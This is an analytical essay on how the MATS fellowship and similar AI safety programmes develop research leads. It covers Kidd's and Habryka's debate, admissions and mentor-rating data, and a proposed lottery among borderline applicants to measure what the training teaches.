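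Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, explained the theory behind such programmes in a 2023 memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. He thinks the field should pursue many lines of research at once, because time may be short and different approaches would fail for different reasons. Extra contributors speed up an existing project, but a new line of research needs someone to lead it.

Contributors are also easier to train or hire. Machine learning engineering courses such as ARENA can grow quickly because they need machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, rather than alignment researchers. In Kidd's view, leads also need their own account of the danger AI poses and of how the work would reduce it, because alignment research offers few clear signs of whether an idea is right and new kinds of AI change which dangers matter.

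As evidence of the shortage, Kidd writes that people had founded few alignment organisations despite massive interest. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. MIRI hired five people as soon as one particular researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. These anecdotes suggest that one lead can make a whole team possible, but they don't show how people become leads.

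Kidd's answer is mentoring, because mentors give quick feedback, steer people away from predictable mistakes and pass on knowledge they have never written down. He shares Shimi's concern that newcomers may simply adopt a mentor's view, and advises them to learn it thoroughly without deferring to it. He points out that some MATS fellows have published useful criticisms of their mentors' agendas. This is some evidence that fellows don't simply copy their mentors, but the fellows who wrote those criticisms may already have been that independent when they arrived.

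Mentors may learn from the programme too. MATS reported that its winter 2023–24 mentors became 18% better at mentoring on average, though this figure probably comes from the mentors' own estimates. If it is even roughly right, the programme slightly eases the shortage of mentors that limits it.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams and colleagues describe three types of people these teams need. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiments. Iterators advance existing agendas through fast, well-chosen experiments. Amplifiers manage and support research. The types overlap more as people gain experience, and an experienced Iterator can lead a team, but judging which agendas to set is mainly the Connector's skill.

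| Type | How they develop | How selectors recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Wide reading and long debate with experts | Conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Iterator | Many experiments, plus discussion of the field | Papers, code and test scores |
| Amplifier | Ordinary work experience, sometimes coaching | Management experience |

On this account, Connectors develop with practice, but slowly, and they are the hardest to spot early. Only a few interviewees thought that measures of general intelligence or a programming test would identify them.

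The 2024 interviews seem to conflict with Kidd's memo, because few organisations wanted to hire another Connector. Small organisations usually form around one person's idea and need people to carry it out. One interviewee complained about the many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

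Both accounts could be right. An organisation that already has an agenda doesn't need a second one, so a shortage of leads would keep some organisations from starting, and interviews with existing employers can't reveal those. But the interviews also suggest that many people in the field wanted to set agendas, while few had agendas that others wanted to fund. A programme that encouraged more people to try would not fix that unless it also improved their judgment.

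### What employers and funders look for

By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed for its next study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. The study calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive" skill to cultivate. Employers relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, rather than on credentials, interviews or publications. But they often found three months too short to judge a researcher's independence.

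If employers rely so heavily on seeing people work, a fellowship can improve fellows' careers simply by letting employers see their work. Of the 123 respondents to a 2025 alumni survey on how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together had more than twice as many mentions. A fellow who gets a better job through a reference has benefited from MATS but may not have gained any judgment.

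Funders seem more willing to train people for some roles than for others. Coefficient Giving searches for founders, but its grantmakers often learn on the job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Julian Hazell joined the funder straight from graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical strategy. Another grantmaker, who had also started young, told the review's author that it is usually better to hire a young person who shares the funder's values and give them time to learn than to hire an experienced outsider. Funders may treat the two roles differently because new grantmakers have colleagues to check their decisions and founders often don't.

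The review's author was a fellow in the field-building track at Astra, another AI safety fellowship, where she had a mentor and six months to develop full-time. She cannot imagine having entered field-building from outside AI safety without such an opportunity. She also notes that Astra and MATS may look for different people, so a candidate one rejects might suit the other. She found only anecdotes, and no systematic data, on whether AI safety is short of leaders.

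### Who gets in, and whether fellows have improved

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The 2025 rate was about 7% excluding people who didn't finish the application. In practice, applicants now need some research output, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

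MATS alumni could therefore get better without any improvement in training. Suppose that applicants were equally good in 2022 and 2025 and that MATS ranked them by a single score. Those admitted would have scored an average of 1.10 standard deviations above the mean applicant in 2022 and 2.12 in 2025. With identical training, the later fellows would then perform 0.43 standard deviations better if the score had a validity of 0.42, and about 0.2 better if its validity were 0.19.

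But applicants may not have been equally good. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued in reply to Kidd's post that growth attracts people who learn to look like what selectors want. He thought the median fellow had got worse with each of the last few cohorts, and said that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed, and replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. He conceded that a smaller share of fellows now seemed to be strong Connectors, although he thought their number had grown with the programme.

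Habryka and Kidd were partly judging fellows by different standards. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and he saw nothing wrong with it.

Kidd and Habryka disagreed much less about whether taste can be learned. Kidd wrote that founding an organisation, like research, is best learned by doing, and that most of the technical mentors Habryka respects seem to think fellows can learn taste and strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he doubts that MATS should recruit people who don't seem to care deeply about the risk. He also doubts that good researchers necessarily know what matters most for the field. If he is right about that, mentors may be able to teach fellows how to run a project well but not which agenda to choose.

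Kidd supported his view with the example of Neel Nanda. When Kidd first asked him to mentor, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the most impactful mentors and researchers in AI safety. Nanda may have grown into the role, or Kidd may have spotted someone who would have succeeded anyway.

MATS does little formal teaching on how to choose a research agenda. Kidd said that it had often tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but that few fellows engaged with them. A mentor in the same discussion pointed out that even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results. A short fellowship may therefore give people more practice at running experiments, where feedback is quick, and less at choosing what to work on.

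Simon Lermen, a fellow in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, guessed in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* that the quality of fellows had fallen slightly between the two. The earlier cohort had a few people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. Someone replied that early cohorts might have been weaker on average but still produced more outstanding people, because their members varied more in ability.

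This could matter a lot for finding research leads. Suppose ability is normally distributed in two cohorts, one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the other with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1.9% of the first cohort would be above 2.5, compared with 1.1% of the second. A programme could therefore raise the average ability of its fellows and still admit fewer exceptional ones.

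### What the admissions data show

*MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), an analysis of MATS's applications and mentor ratings, provides some data on this dispute. It is on a website separate from MATS's own and reads like an internal planning document, but because it has no named author, its figures deserve more caution than those MATS has published. The table shows mentors' ratings of fellows in four cohorts, averaged across several qualities.

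| Cohort | Fellows | Average out of 10 | Middle half of ratings | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

Kidd and Habryka wrote before the ninth cohort began. Across the previous three cohorts, average ratings didn't rise consistently, as Kidd said they had, but they didn't fall either. The sixth cohort had the widest spread of ratings but the smallest share of high ones, so the table doesn't show a loss of outstanding people. The table isn't conclusive, though, because mentors changed between cohorts and may have judged fellows against rising expectations.

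The ratings are also a weak measure of research leadership. Mentors scored domain skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not skill at choosing problems. A single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores.

A coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them, according to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, another part of the analysis. In three cohorts, applicants who passed selection had higher coding scores than those who did not in 70% to 78% of pairwise comparisons. Among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The pooled correlation was about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

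The analysis recommends giving the test less weight. But selecting applicants narrows the range of scores, which weakens these correlations. Selection can even turn them negative, because people admitted despite poor coding scores presumably had other strengths. The test could still be useful for rejecting applicants who would struggle.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used education, coding scores, areas of expertise and, in two cohorts, reviewers' scores to predict mentor ratings. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The paper's summary puts the maximum at about a quarter, which doesn't match the 34%. In groups this small, several measures together will always appear to explain some of the variation by chance. A standard correction for this reduces the figures to roughly 0%, 25% and 13%.

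That doesn't necessarily mean the selection is poor, because even a structured interview, with a validity of 0.42, explains only about 18% of the differences in performance. Most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained and could come from the project, the match between mentor and fellow, or how generously each mentor rates.

In 2026, MATS also tried to measure research taste directly, with a test in which 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors shortlisted 47% of those who exceeded expectations, compared with 12% of those who fell below them. Test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with applicants' overall scores, so the test either measured something different or was very noisy. Mentors apparently saw the results, so their choices may show only that they trusted the test. The analysis has no data yet on whether high scorers did better research.

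The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the best group's 64.4. An unsupervised written test of taste may soon be of little use for judging the people who take it.

### A lottery near the cutoff

MATS could find out how much it teaches by holding a lottery among borderline applicants. In summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on waiting lists. Mentors could admit their clear favourites, about 60 people, directly and fill the other 60 places at random from 120 applicants near the cutoff, about half of whom they would normally have admitted. Each mentor would draw only from their own shortlist, so nobody would have to supervise a fellow they didn't want.

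The lottery would only slightly lower the quality of the people admitted. If mentors' rankings had a validity of 0.42, people admitted by lottery would perform about 0.06 standard deviations worse on average than those the mentors would otherwise have picked. Applicants who lost the lottery would miss a valuable opportunity, but about as many people miss it now.

| When | What researchers would measure in both groups | What a gap could mean |
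|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Judgments of past projects with known results, and a short research agenda | Chance, since nobody has had the training |
| After one year | The same tasks with new material | Better judgment |
| After three years | Jobs, funding and publications | Better judgment, contacts or reputation |
| After five years | Whether they lead an agenda that outside researchers build on | Any of these, with more time to show |

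Everyone would write their agenda under supervision so that AI models couldn't do the work, and several experts would rate each agenda without knowing who wrote it. If winners got better jobs but proposed no better agendas, MATS would mostly be helping them through contacts and reputation. If their agendas were also better, that would be much stronger evidence of training than any alumni list.

MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so the lottery would put 180 people in each group annually. One year would be enough to detect an improvement in judgment of 0.3 standard deviations, and two years would be enough for a rise from 30% to 40% in a common outcome, such as still working in AI safety. Leading an agenda is rarer. If winning the lottery doubled people's chance of doing so from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to detect the difference, or nearly two and a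 half years of cohorts.

Some losers would reapply and get in later, so researchers should keep comparing the groups as the lottery made them and then adjust for attendance:

effect of attending = (winners' average − losers' average) / (share of winners who attend − share of losers who attend)

If winners scored 0.2 standard deviations higher, 90% of them attended, and 25% of losers got in later, the estimated effect of attending would be 0.2 / (0.90 − 0.25), or about 0.31 standard deviations. This assumes that the offer itself makes no difference to people who don't attend, and that a later place helps as much as an earlier one.

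Applicants who lose the lottery could also join Astra or another fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The lottery would therefore compare MATS with the next best option rather than with no training. A funder of MATS needs that comparison, but a small gap between winners and losers wouldn't show that fellowships in general teach nothing.

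Researchers would also have to keep track of nearly everyone. Only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes answered a 2024 survey by MATS, and people it had rejected would have less reason to reply. If rejected applicants who later succeeded were the least likely to answer, the programme would look more effective than it was. Paying people to respond and checking public records would reduce this bias.

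A serious limitation is that the best applicants would be outside the lottery. MATS staff have written that the top one to five scholars in a cohort could plausibly account for most of its impact. If judgment depends on a trait that shows only with training, these may also be the people who gain most. To study the clear favourites without turning any away, MATS could give a random half of them extra time with a mentor to work on their own agendas. Two years of cohorts would put 180 people in each half, again enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on judgment.

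If the lottery began in autumn 2027 and ran for two years, the last five-year results would arrive in 2034. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd called 2033 a decent central estimate for when AI will match human abilities in general. Funders who share that view would have to rely mainly on the one-year results.
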